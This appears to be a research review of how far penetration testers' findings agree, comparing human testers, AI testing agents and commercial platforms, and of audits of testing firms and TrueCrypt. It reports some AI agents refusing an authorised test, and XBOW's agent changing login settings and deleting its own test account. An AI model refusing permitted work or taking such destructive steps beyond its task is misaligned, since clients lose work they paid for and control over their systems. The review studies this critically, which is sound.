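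| Agent | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with models from three companies | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration scored higher than nine of the ten people, but it would have ranked third by number of valid findings, behind P1 and P4. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network.

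The agents' findings were much less reliable. About a third of their 41 submissions were false or duplicates, compared with 2 of the 71 from people. In one case ARTEMIS tried a default password, received a status code that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately.

People and agents also missed different flaws, partly because they used different tools. ARTEMIS could not operate a graphical interface, and it missed that Windows machines could be controlled through TinyPilot, which eight people had found. It reported minor configuration errors on the same devices instead. An older iDRAC server had the same weakness that six people found on a newer one, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the people gave up. Both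 ARTEMIS configurations connected from the command line, ignored the certificate problem and got in. One of them also reported a research server that let anyone connect and was hosting malware. None of the titles of the ten people's findings match it.

The differences among the agents are harder to judge. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations to the models' strength, but they report only one run of each, so some of the gap may be run-to-run variation. GPT-5 produced 6 valid findings in ARTEMIS and 4 in each of two other agents, which suggests that the surrounding software also matters. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

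### Seven cheap freelancers and one login form

On a small target, testers have little choice about where to look. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes an informal experiment in which a researcher posing as an ordinary client hired seven freelancers from an online marketplace. He paid them between $20 and $400 to test a single login form, in which he had planted two serious flaws. Finding either flaw required manual work.

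One was a spelling mistake. After any login attempt, even a failed one, the site sent a cookie that would give its holder administrator rights. Browsers ignored the cookie because the name of the instruction that sets it was missing its last letter, but a tester who read the raw response could set the cookie by hand.

The other looked like SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form alters the site's database query, but the form had a hard-coded password that happened to match standard test strings for that attack. Typing one of those strings let the tester in. A tester could discover the password by unscrambling a deliberately obscured query in the site's response.

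Five of the seven testers found neither flaw. The $400 tester found the spelling mistake but not the password. A $40 tester got in with the test string but reported an SQL injection, which would have sent a developer looking for the wrong fault. Together the seven made 2 of a possible 14 detections, and no two found the same flaw.

Much of what the others reported came straight from automated tools. The $35 report consisted mostly of output from Nessus, a commercial scanner, and the $100 report relied on two other scanners. Two testers logged in to a decoy server that the researcher had set up to watch them, and believed they had broken into the real one. Another ran a malicious script that the researcher had left in the site's response, although he claimed in his report that he had checked it.

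All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews on the marketplace. The author puts the usual price of a penetration test between $1,000 and more than $100,000, so the experiment is very weak evidence about established firms. It is better evidence that buyers cannot judge quality from reviews, since a client with no second report to compare cannot tell what a tester missed.

### Job candidates on one application

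Silent Signal's *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (2025) describes a better-qualified group. The security company, which has about 20 staff, hired 14 penetration testers over nine years, using one small web application, a database of mushrooms, to help assess candidates. Candidates had 72 hours to find as many vulnerabilities as they could, demonstrate them and write a report as if for a client.

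The application displayed text from its web address on the page without cleaning it up properly, which is the usual cause of cross-site scripting. A crude filter blocked the most common attacks. Some candidates didn't get past the filter and concluded that an attacker could only change the appearance of the page. About half found a way past it and proved that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser. Candidates who noticed the same behaviour could therefore submit different findings, depending on whether they kept trying.

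The more serious flaw let visitors send queries directly to the database. Another crude filter blocked requests that named the table of users, but a slightly different form of query avoided it. Among candidates who submitted a report and held the OSCP, a well-known qualification for penetration testers, two thirds did not get past this filter. Silent Signal considers both flaws typical of its daily work and thinks even a junior tester should be able to find and demonstrate them.

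The reports also contained false positives. A surprising number of candidates claimed that the application had a memory-corruption flaw, based only on the error message it returned for very long requests. Silent Signal eventually started rejecting candidates for this alone.

Most candidates rated severity by gut feeling, and some experienced ones could not defend their ratings in the interview. For well-known software, they instead copied the published score without asking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in this application. Some rated flaws in the old Oracle database as high although exploiting them required access that the application did not provide.

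These figures come from Silent Signal's recollections of its own recruitment, and the company does not say how many candidates there were. Job applicants may also be weaker testers than people who already have the job. The application changed little over nine years, so some candidates may have known the answers, which would make the results look better than they should.

### Five testers and 104 separate challenges

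An experiment by XBOW, a company that sells an automated testing tool, gave a very different result. de Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, reports that the company hired five penetration testers from leading firms and gave them 40 hours to solve 104 web security challenges. Other testing firms had written the challenges for the experiment. Each challenge hid a piece of text, called a flag, that a tester could obtain only by exploiting the challenge's security flaw.

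The most senior tester, who had over 20 years of experience, solved 85% of the challenges. The next most senior solved 59%, and XBOW says only that the other three scored 59% or less. Together, the five solved 87.5%.

The best tester solved about 88 challenges and the whole group about 91, so the other four together solved about 3 that he did not. The second-best tester solved about 61, and the best tester must also have solved at least 58 of those. The Jaccard index for the two is therefore between about 0.64 and 0.69, compared with an average of 0.10 on the university network.

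The task explains most of the difference. Each challenge was a separate small site, the testers knew that every one contained a flaw, and finding the flag confirmed that they had succeeded. They did not have to decide where to look, whether something odd was really a vulnerability or whether it was worth reporting. Their results depended mostly on skill, and also on speed, since 40 hours allows 23 minutes per challenge. The weaker testers solved roughly a subset of what the strongest one solved, and a second tester's results added very little.

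De Moor is XBOW's founder, and the post was written mainly to show that the company's tool also scored 85%, in 28 minutes. The company had an interest in that comparison, but less obviously in how the five people compared with one another. One of the five was a very strong tester, which makes the spread look larger than it might in a more typical group.

### Why the testers' findings differ

Skill appears to affect how many flaws a tester finds. On the university network, the four people who rated their own hacking ability at 8 out of 10 found 13, 13, 8 and 5 valid flaws, while the six who rated themselves 6 or 7 found between 3 and 7 each. Strong credentials did not guarantee many findings, as the tester who found 5 runs a penetration testing firm and has discovered critical flaws in widely used software. With only ten people and self-assessed ratings, the relationship could be partly luck.

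Skill explains much less of why the testers found different flaws. If it were the main reason, the stronger testers would have found most of the flaws that the weaker testers found, as in XBOW's test, where they found nearly all of them. On the network, P10 ranked eighth of the ten testers by total score, but 5 of P10's 6 findings appeared in no other tester's report.

The flaws that only one person reported were also not especially hard to find. Lin and colleagues rated each flaw's difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, where 2 means that a vulnerability scanner can detect it. Of the 41 flaws that only one person reported, 25 are rated 2 and another three are rated 1. All ten testers ran network scans at the start, so many of them probably had evidence of these flaws in their results but didn't pursue it or thought it too minor to report. A fixed list of checks might raise the overlap on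 such flaws more than better training would.

Early in the test, P2 saw the user directory in the scan results and noted that it was "less interesting but still worth investigating later". P2 never went back to it. Three other testers reported it, and two of those findings were rated critical. P2 had the second-highest score of the ten testers and almost certainly had the skill to exploit it.

An additional experiment with ARTEMIS supports this. The researchers chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once, though it found one, an SQL injection, only with the most detailed hint. They conclude that the agent had more difficulty recognising promising leads than carrying out attacks. Stronger hints did not always help. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw with the strongest and third-strongest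 hints but missed it with the second-strongest, which looks like chance.

In the university study, testers' active time did not correlate with success. This measure is crude because the researchers based it on typing, and some testers started long scans and came back later for the results. P1, who had the highest score, also did a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine, which may partly explain that score. The limit of about ten hours mattered more than the differences in active time. Most commercial tests last one to two weeks, and these testers were still submitting new findings towards the end. With more time, each would have found more, and by the formula r/(2 − r) their reports would have overlapped more.

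Testers' habits and specialities explain much of the variation in findings. Nine of P4's 13 findings were outdated software with publicly known flaws, while P1 reported mostly weaknesses in websites and network services. P10 looked at how machines on the network identify themselves and protect their traffic. At least half of the valid findings of P6, P7 and P9 concerned the TinyPilot devices. Lin and colleagues also observed that some testers worked through the stages of an attack in order and documented each step, while others jumped from one opportunity to the next. The best two combined automated scans with careful manual analysis, and the weaker ones relied too much on their tools.

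In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, 124 freelance developers reviewed code, which is a different task from attacking a running system. They also differed in which problems they noticed, and they paid attention to security only intermittently. Prompting them beforehand to think of themselves in one of three roles made no significant difference.

It is difficult to tell whether a tester's findings reflect habit or chance. A second test by P4 would produce much the same list if P4 always looks for outdated software, but might not if P4 only happened to start there. Only repeated tests would show which, but a tester who returns to the same network remembers it. Researchers could instead give the same people several comparable networks, with a fresh copy of each network for every tester so that nobody's attacks or repairs affected anyone else.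 *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa Study, in which professional attackers spent two days on identical copies of a simulated network. The study shows that at least the copies are practical, but its purpose was to see how decoys affect attackers, so the results do not show how far the attackers' findings agreed.

Bug bounty programmes offer a check on a much larger scale. In these programmes a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and normally only the first person to report each one is paid. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30 to 40% of submissions are duplicates. On the university network, 20 of the 69 valid findings, or 29%, repeated another tester's finding. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a bounty programme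 may attract hundreds of people over several years, and they concentrate on the easier bugs. Still, both figures are far lower than they would be if most testers found most of the flaws.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) reports that in the bounty programmes it covers, a person's chance of finding another new bug in the same programme fell sharply with each one found, and the rising rewards did not make up for it. That person presumably would not have thought to look for many of the remaining bugs, but someone with different habits might. This is a reason for a client with money for two tests to hire a different tester the second time.

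## AI-driven testing tools run on the same application

Several companies now sell security tests that AI agents carry out, and some claim that these are better, cheaper and faster than conventional ones. An agent chooses where to look and when to give up, as a human tester does, but researchers can rerun it from a clean start, as they can a scanner, and measure how much its results vary. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell such tools, and several of them tested the same application.

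### Two platforms on two random applications

Carettoni and Trummer (2026), in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, compared the platforms of Aikido and XBOW for the security consultancy Doyensec. They narrowed a public list of self-hosted software to 442 web applications and drew two at random: Fider, which collects feature requests from a product's users, and Photoview, a gallery for photographers. Both platforms tested both applications, at $4,000 per test. Doyensec staff then checked every finding by reading the code and, where possible, exploiting the flaw.

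Aikido paid for the study. Carettoni and Trummer say Aikido had no part in collecting or presenting the results, although it had some input into the study's constraints. The random draw also limited what Aikido could influence, and its tool found fewer valid flaws than XBOW on one of the two applications.

| | Fider | Photoview |
|---|---|---|
| Aikido's valid findings | 17 of 19 | 32 of 32 |
| XBOW's valid findings | 24 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
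| Found by both | 3 | 4 |
| Jaccard index | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Estimated total (capture-recapture) | 136 | 56 |

Aikido had 49 valid findings in total and XBOW had 31. Only 3 of the 83 findings they submitted were false, so errors don't explain the low overlap. The difference in list length explains some of it on Photoview, where XBOW found only 7 flaws and Aikido found 4 of those. The index could not have exceeded 0.22 on Photoview, but it could have reached 0.71 on Fider.

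Doyensec's reviewers rated all three shared findings on Fider as low severity. Each platform also reported flaws in Fider that the reviewers rated high or critical, but none of these appeared on both lists. Only Aikido reported a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. The platforms agreed more on serious flaws in Photoview, where they shared one critical and one high-severity finding.

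Aikido has published conflicting counts of the shared findings. *Aikido vs XBOW*, a summary by Frelas on the company's website, gives a total of 3 across both applications, but a blog post by Frelas gives 3 for Fider and 4 for Photoview. The correct total is 7, as confirmed by Doyensec's list of the matching pairs by identifier.

### Why the estimated totals are unreliable

The figure of 136 flaws in Fider is unreliable, mainly because the platforms had different access. Aikido logged in as both an administrator and an ordinary member. XBOW did not support tests with several users, and its support staff recommended a single administrator account. An administrator can reach more of the application, but a tool with one account will have trouble detecting that one user can read another user's data.

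XBOW's agent also changed Fider's login settings and later deleted the account it was using. Doyensec had to block those functions so the test could continue, and warns that XBOW may have missed some login flaws as a result. The two platforms were therefore somewhat like testers with different specialities, whose findings overlap too little and so push the estimate up.

It is also uncertain which findings match. Carettoni and Trummer compared the lists quickly at the end of the project and suspected that a closer look at root causes would reveal more matches. For example, both platforms reported missing or badly configured security headers, which are instructions that a site sends to the visitor's browser. The reviewers counted these as different findings because the two lists of headers only partly overlapped. With three more matches on Fider, the Jaccard index would rise to 0.17 and the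 estimate would fall from 136 to 68. Seven of XBOW's Fider findings also had the same root cause, and counting them as one would lower the estimate further, to about 51. The formula suggests that both platforms missed many flaws, but its total is too uncertain to quote.

Frelas attributes Aikido's lead to its access to source code and says that XBOW tests with "no code context". Doyensec's report contradicts this. Its general description of the setup says that both platforms received the code, and it describes uploading Fider's code to XBOW, whose guide says that this improves results. The report is less explicit about Photoview, for which it shows only the upload page. Frelas's blog post also wrongly says that the platforms had the same credentials. The difference in credentials is a much better documented explanation for Aikido's lead than access to source code, though XBOW may have made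 less use of the code it had.

### The leader changes with the application and the counting rule

Doyensec's comparison had a different winner on each application. XBOW led Aikido 24 to 17 on Fider, but Aikido led 32 to 7 on Photoview. Two applications are too few to show which platform is generally better, as Carettoni and Trummer acknowledge.

Three other vendors, Hacktron, Strobes and Escape, then tested the same version of Fider with their own tools and compared the results with Doyensec's. Strobes published its results in *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026*, and Escape published those of its tool, Cascade, in *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark*. Escape also tested Photoview, and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on both applications without Cascade's surrounding software.

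| Tool | Who checked the findings | Valid on Fider | Valid on Photoview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strobes | Strobes | 45 | – |
| Cascade, with source code | Escape | 28 | 28 |
| Hacktron | Hacktron | 27 | – |
| Cascade, without source code | Escape | 26 | 12 |
| XBOW | Doyensec | 24 | 7 |
| Aikido | Doyensec | 17 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone, with source code | Escape | 7 | 8 |

On Fider, the products whose own vendors checked the findings all ranked above the two that Doyensec checked. We would expect this if vendors mostly publish tests that they win, so the ranking is very weak evidence. Strobes' claim of 45 findings with no false positives is the hardest to accept. Its page lists three confirmed exploitable findings from six conventional scanners in one place and none in another.

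The results depend as much on how findings are counted as on which application is tested. Escape sorted the findings by severity, using Doyensec's ratings for Aikido and XBOW and its own for Cascade. The weighted score in the table gives 5 points for each critical or high finding, 2 for each medium, 1 for each low and none for informational findings. Some of the numbers are calculated from Escape's severity counts because Escape failed to subtract XBOW's six informational findings on Fider in its text.

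| Application and rule | Aikido | XBOW | Cascade, with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fider, all valid findings | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| Fider, without informational findings | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| Fider, critical and high only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fider, weighted score | 35 | 37 | 55 |
| Photoview, all valid findings | 32 | 7 | 28 |
| Photoview, without informational findings | 24 | 5 | 28 |
| Photoview, critical and high only | 6 | 2 | 7 |
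| Photoview, weighted score | 57 | 15 | 65 |

On Fider, XBOW reported seven more findings than Aikido, but only one more when informational findings are excluded and no more when only serious flaws are counted. On Photoview, Aikido leads by raw count and Cascade leads under the other three rules. Escape says that Cascade's lead holds under any scheme that ranks high-severity findings above medium and medium above low, but this is true only if informational findings score zero. If they scored one point each, Aikido and Cascade would tie at 65.

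Different people rated Aikido's and Cascade's findings. Doyensec's reviewers changed eight of Aikido's Photoview findings to informational, a rating none had before. Escape's own staff rated Cascade's Photoview findings, and none are informational. A stricter outside reviewer might well have removed Cascade's lead.

Cascade reported 28 findings on Photoview with the source code and 12 without it, but on Fider it reported 28 and 26. Escape says Cascade found the same number of serious flaws with and without the code, and concludes that it missed none when it worked without the code. Equal counts don't prove this, because two runs that each find seven serious flaws may not find the same ones.

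Replacing the language model inside a tool can change the results just as much. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran Hacktron's software on Fider with eight different models. The models found between 3 and 11 of 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had since repaired. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both found 11, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found the account takeover that Aikido had reported. The surrounding software also mattered, since GPT-5.5 found only 7 when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The paper reports one result per model, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

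Doyensec could not see which models Aikido and XBOW used, so a company that buys the same product twice could have its system tested by a different model the second time without being told.

### Severity ratings

Doyensec's reviewers kept 69% of Aikido's severity ratings and 68% of XBOW's. Researchers changed a similar share, about a third, of the human testers' ratings on the university network. Doyensec lowered 23 of the 25 ratings it changed. The platforms often misjudged how sensitive the exposed data was. Aikido rated one Photoview flaw as high although it revealed only an image's path, title and identifier, and the reviewers lowered it to medium.

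Hacktron did much worse. When the company reviewed its tool's severity ratings, it upheld only 22% of them. The tool had marked 20 findings as critical or high, and the company kept 6 at those levels.

Aikido and XBOW gave the same rating to two of the seven findings they shared. XBOW rated four higher than Aikido did and one lower. After the review, the ratings matched for all seven, although a different Doyensec researcher had checked each platform's findings. The sample is tiny, and a peer reviewer may have aligned the ratings, but the result suggests that one firm with a common standard can remove much of this disagreement.

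### The same tool, run again

None of these vendors reports running its product twice on Fider or Photoview under the same conditions. Other researchers have done repeated runs, mostly with models that read source code instead of attacking a live site.

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes an early test by Semgrep, which sells code scanners. Semgrep ran the same prompt three times on each of three large Python applications, looking for flaws that give one user access to another's data. On one application the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which overlapped only partly. Even if all 3 had been among the 11, the Jaccard index for those two runs would be 0.27. Semgrep thinks the agents lose details when they compress what they have read to save space, but did not test this.

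The models in that test are now old, but results from newer ones still vary. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three repeats. Gemini came close, while other models' chances of finding the known flaw were comparable to a coin flip.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) gives a better measure because it compares only confirmed findings. Two runs of the same model had a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.83, depending on the model. This variation was large enough to reverse the result of one experiment, in which changing the information given to GPT-5.5 appeared to reduce its findings by 17 in the first run and increase them by 5 in the second. Most of the vendors' comparisons use a single run.

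*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports the most repeat runs. It describes a tool that uses past security patches to find flaws. The tool ran ten times with identical settings on Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Every run started from the same 30,594 possible matches, and a language model then judged which were real bugs. Together, the runs reported 243 different bugs, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

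The published averages also allow an estimate of the overlap between two runs. Three runs together found 75.8% of the 243 bugs, or about 184. The second run added 32 of these and the third added 18, so an average run found about 134. Two runs together found about 166 and shared about 102, for a Jaccard index of about 0.61.

Applying the capture-recapture formula to only two of these runs would give an estimate of 134 × 134 / 102, or about 176 bugs, but the ten runs together reported 243. The estimate is too low because the model finds some bugs far more often than others. Some of the reported bugs may be false positives.

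*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated attacks on running applications, which are closer to a penetration test. Most of its authors work for Ethiack, a security company. Each tool ran three times against three applications with 108 known flaws, and no run found them all. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average run of Strix, an open-source tool, found only a little over half of what its three runs found together. Pooling runs with the same model helped PentAGI, another open-source tool, less because its false positives accumulated too. PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar test by Aikido, in which three runs found substantially more than one for most of the ten models.

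In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Snyk (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the findings with those of its own code scanner, which gives the same output every time. When a model found something the scanner had also reported, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 findings the scanner had not reported, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

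The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because Snyk used two matching rules. It counted a finding on the scanner's list as a match if the type of flaw was right, but it counted an extra finding as a repeat only if the type, file and line were all the same. The same flaw reported one line away would therefore count as new.

A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one of Snyk's applications, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query without sending it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed and that Snyk thinks is real. Models can also miss the same flaws every time. In all five runs on the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting missed every path-traversal flaw, a type that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Repeating a test therefore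 helps only with flaws that the model finds some of the time.

### Forty-five agents on fifteen projects

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of organising many copies of one model. In one, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could choose where to look, review each other's findings and specialise. In the other, each agent searched an assigned part of the code without communicating with the others.

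With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21. Only 12 were on both lists, a Jaccard index of 0.04. The index is low mostly because the lists differ so much in length. It could not have exceeded 0.08 even if the group had found everything the separate agents did, and the group did find more than half of it. The separate agents would have added only 9 vulnerabilities to the group's list, although Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary.

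The conditions were also unequal. The coordinated agents processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Another agent, not a person, made the final decision on whether the coordinated group's findings were valid. The experiment shows that agents find different flaws when they look in different places, but it shows little about how much two teams with the same scope and budget would agree.

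Anthropic also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. So 45 copies of one model are unlikely to be as independent as 45 people, even though their runs vary.

### Compared with people and older scanners

The overlap between Aikido and XBOW was 0.08 on Fider and 0.11 on Photoview, almost the same as the average of 0.10 between pairs of professionals on the university network. Both figures are far lower than the 0.5 or more for the best web scanners on WackoPicko. They fall within the range for container scanners, where one pair reached 0.69 and about half of the pairs were below 0.1.

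We can't conclude from these numbers that AI tools diverge as much as people, because the professionals searched a large network, while Fider is a single small application. If people agree more on small targets, as seems likely, the two platforms may have diverged more than two competent people would have on Fider. Doyensec deliberately left human testers out, so nobody has tested this. The AI agents on the university network worked alongside people, but too few of the agents produced valid findings for a useful comparison.

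The lack of repeated runs is a second problem. The index for Aikido and XBOW is lower than any of the figures for one model run twice, which suggests that the platforms search differently. But the repeated-run figures come from models reading source code, and the platforms' different logins could account for part of the gap. A fair test would run each platform several times on fresh copies of the same application, with the same accounts, and apply one matching rule to all the results.

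Until someone does that, a buyer has only rough indications. On Fider, Aikido added 14 valid findings to XBOW's 24, an increase of 58%. On Pillow, a second run of the same tool added about 24% to the first run's findings. The two tests are very different, but their results, like the evidence on human testers, favour switching testers.

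## What is known about whole firms: interviews and repeated audits

A client who wants a different tester usually has to hire a different firm, but there is very little evidence on how much firms differ. A firm's report lists its client's weaknesses, so neither side normally publishes it. When Knowles and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2016, they found no empirical study of how effective penetration testing is in practice. No comparison of several established firms' reports on the same target has come to light since. Existing comparisons have used individual professionals, freelancers, job candidates or software.

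Later publications suggest that the gap remains. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) notes that researchers have done little empirical work on how penetration testers do their jobs. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that unclear scoping makes tests hard to compare, citing a study of stakeholders, not an experiment. The security company Rapid7 publishes statistics on its own tests in *Under the Hoodie*, but points out that they come from a single provider.

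CESG, the government agency that ran the CHECK scheme at the time of the interviews, reviewed CHECK reports from many firms. Once a year it asked each firm for two examples that best showed its technical ability, but examples chosen this way are weak evidence of a firm's ordinary work. CREST did not audit reports. Two of the providers Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought it should, but client confidentiality was one of the practical obstacles.

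### Fifty-four interviews in Britain

The best evidence on firms is what buyers and sellers of penetration tests say about them. Knowles and colleagues held 46 interviews with 54 people, nearly all of them in Britain.

| Group | People | Interviews | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers (people at testing firms) | 32 | 27 | 22 |
| Clients | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators (people at certifying, standards and government bodies) | 9 | 9 | 7 |

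Two people were both providers and coordinators, so the rows add up to slightly more than the totals. The clients ranged from companies with fewer than ten employees to a large financial institution, and five represented local government. Of the 22 testing firms, 13 were members of CREST, so the sample leans towards firms that had already passed some outside assessment. Uncertified firms may well vary more.

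The interviewees often disagreed about what a penetration test is, mainly because firms differ in how far they exploit the flaws they find. Some firms didn't exploit anything by default. For a suspected SQL injection, their testers might type a single apostrophe into a form, see a database error and stop there. One provider said that most of its clients disliked exploitation. Others said that short engagements left no time to test attack code safely. Limiting exploitation affects the list of findings as well as the evidence for each one, because a tester who stops at the error message may never see the machines that breaking into the server would have let them reach. Some clients avoided this problem by granting access as if the attack had worked.

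Clients often could not tell providers apart, even among firms with CHECK or CREST approval. One said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Providers complained that clients bought mainly on price and gave them little chance to discuss what was needed. Eighteen providers and five clients supported common definitions for the different kinds of test, although the researchers did not have time to ask everyone.

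Some clients may also have wanted a narrow test. British public bodies had to pass a CHECK test to join the network that connects them, and several clients believed that other organisations were deliberately leaving systems out so that testers would find less. Two CHECK providers had heard the same. This is hearsay, since nobody is reported as admitting to it, but the need to pass did give organisations a reason to do it. A short list of findings could therefore reflect a small scope more than good security, and a second firm with a wider brief would find much more.

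The firms were more alike in how they agreed on the scope. Most used questionnaires, wrote similar proposals and worked with inside information from the client. Some clients, including larger ones, complained about too many questionnaires and too few meetings.

### Every firm has its own method

No provider followed a single published methodology. Sixteen of the 32 people mentioned OWASP, though only three named its testing guide. Ten mentioned OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST. These figures add up to more than 32 because some people named several. The figures count people, not firms, so two colleagues may have described the same in-house method.

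In *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, a 2015 white paper on the same interviews, Knowles, Baron and McGarr also report that all the providers described their methodology as their own, with some influence from community standards. One described the sources as "whatever's available". Knowles and colleagues suspected that some providers named public methods mainly to show that their own had outside influences.

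Knowles and colleagues point out that firms without a shared method may still cover a system adequately, and providers said they found as many vulnerabilities as they could in the time available. But a client who read "aligned to OWASP" in two proposals had learned very little about whether the two firms would run the same checks.

### Uneven reports and incompatible severity scales

Providers were satisfied with their own reports and mostly scathing about their competitors', as might be expected. Clients had less reason to be biased, but they disagreed with one another. One said the reports he had seen were "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format", meaning that the firm had passed on a scanner's results. Another saw no significant variation in quality.

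Small clients were the most satisfied, while larger ones generally saw more variation. Larger clients tend to have more technical staff, so they are probably better at noticing a weak report. If so, the small clients' satisfaction is poor evidence that their reports were good.

All the providers divided their reports into a section for managers and a technical section, but the contents varied. Only seven of the 32 said they analysed root causes, and only nine said they included a proof of concept, such as a command the client could run to reproduce the flaw. Without one, most clients could not check a finding themselves or confirm that a repair had worked, and had to pay for a retest. One provider called leaving this material out a "business decision".

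Firms also rated severity on different scales. Some clients insisted on CVSS (then version 2.0), but providers complained that its scores often did not reflect real risks or account for how several medium flaws can combine into a serious one. Many instead used high, medium and low, their own variants of CVSS, or a grid that combined several measures. The different scales made it hard for clients to track their progress from year to year or to compare firms, because a client might not be able to tell when two firms agreed about a flaw. Providers strongly opposed a compulsory scale because they saw their ratings as part of what they sold, although some suggested adding the unmodified CVSS score beside their own.

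### Where standards would help, according to the interviews

Knowles and colleagues conclude that standards would help most before and after the technical work. They recommend agreed definitions and minimum service levels for each type of test, and guidelines on what reports should contain. They also want guidance on using test results as evidence in audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. They advise against standardising the testing itself, which providers strongly opposed.

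The study is good evidence that contracts and reports were inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that the technical work was consistent. Knowles and colleagues knew beforehand that the industry was hostile to technical standards and deliberately concentrated on other parts of the process. They largely set aside the technical quality of the findings, which they considered a matter for the bodies that certify individual testers.

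Other evidence suggests that clearer contracts would remove only part of the variation. The ten professionals on the university network had the same brief, but their findings barely overlapped.

The interviews are also more than ten years old, and CVSS has been revised since. The British Standards Institution was a partner in the research and employed one of its three authors. This is some reason to be cautious about the recommendations, but less so about the complaints, which came from both buyers and sellers.

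### TrueCrypt: two audits and the flaws they missed

The people who commission an audit occasionally publish the result. TrueCrypt was a free disk-encryption program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in May 2014. In late 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green, Kenneth White and a group of advisers had begun to organise an independent audit. They raised more than $70,000 from the public, according to *Truecrypt report*, a post on Green's blog Cryptography Engineering.

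The security firm iSEC Partners did the first part of the TrueCrypt audit. Junestam and Guigo (2014), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment*, reported 11 issues in the Windows driver and the bootloader, the program that starts an encrypted computer. They rated four issues as medium severity, four as low and three as informational. Their assignment did not cover the cryptography or the Mac and Linux versions.

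A second team examined the cryptography a year later. Cryptography Services' *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt* (2015) lists four issues, two of them high severity according to Softpedia's *TrueCrypt Audit Completed 2 High Severity Issues Found*.

The two lists have nothing in common, so their Jaccard index is zero, almost entirely because the sponsors had divided the work between the teams. The index also leaves out one point of agreement. Junestam and Guigo had noticed that TrueCrypt did not properly protect a volume's header, which holds its encryption keys, against tampering. Cryptography Services listed this as a vulnerability, but Junestam and Guigo only mentioned it in their summary because they thought an attacker could not reliably exploit it. The pair is also a poor test of how firms differ, since iSEC and Cryptography Services both belonged to NCC Group.

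In September 2015 James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google, reported two more flaws in the Windows driver. One let a program with ordinary user rights take control of the whole computer by remapping the main system drive (Forshaw, 2015). The other let one user open another user's encrypted volumes while they were in use. Both affected version 7.1a (Openwall, 2015), which iSEC had reviewed.

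The first audit missed these flaws even though Junestam and Guigo's brief explicitly included ways for a local user to gain the driver's privileges. In a tweet that Cyber Defense Magazine reproduces, Forshaw said that the audit had reviewed this specific code, and that such flaws are easy to miss because Windows drivers are so complex. The second flaw, a serious one, is in Ntdriver.c, a file the two engineers had read closely enough to find three of iSEC's 11 issues there, none rated above low.

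The severity of the second flaw is hard to judge because it depends on the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2015-7359* (2017), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 7.8 (high) under version 3 of CVSS and 4.6 (medium) under version 2.

### A third team checks the first two

Germany's information security office asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to examine TrueCrypt because the German government had approved an encryption product that contained parts of it. In *Security Analysis of TrueCrypt*, Baluda, Fuchs and colleagues (2015) also rechecked all 15 findings from the two audits by hand and considered only one a high practical threat.

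Baluda and colleagues agreed with many of the first audit's observations but often thought that they mattered less. For example, iSEC had rated several memory errors in the code that unpacks the bootloader as medium severity. Baluda and colleagues concluded that these errors did not endanger the program at all, because an attacker would have to replace the packed bootloader on the disk to exploit them, and anyone who could do that could put malicious code in the replacement. iSEC's auditors, Junestam and Guigo, had made nearly the same point but kept the medium rating.

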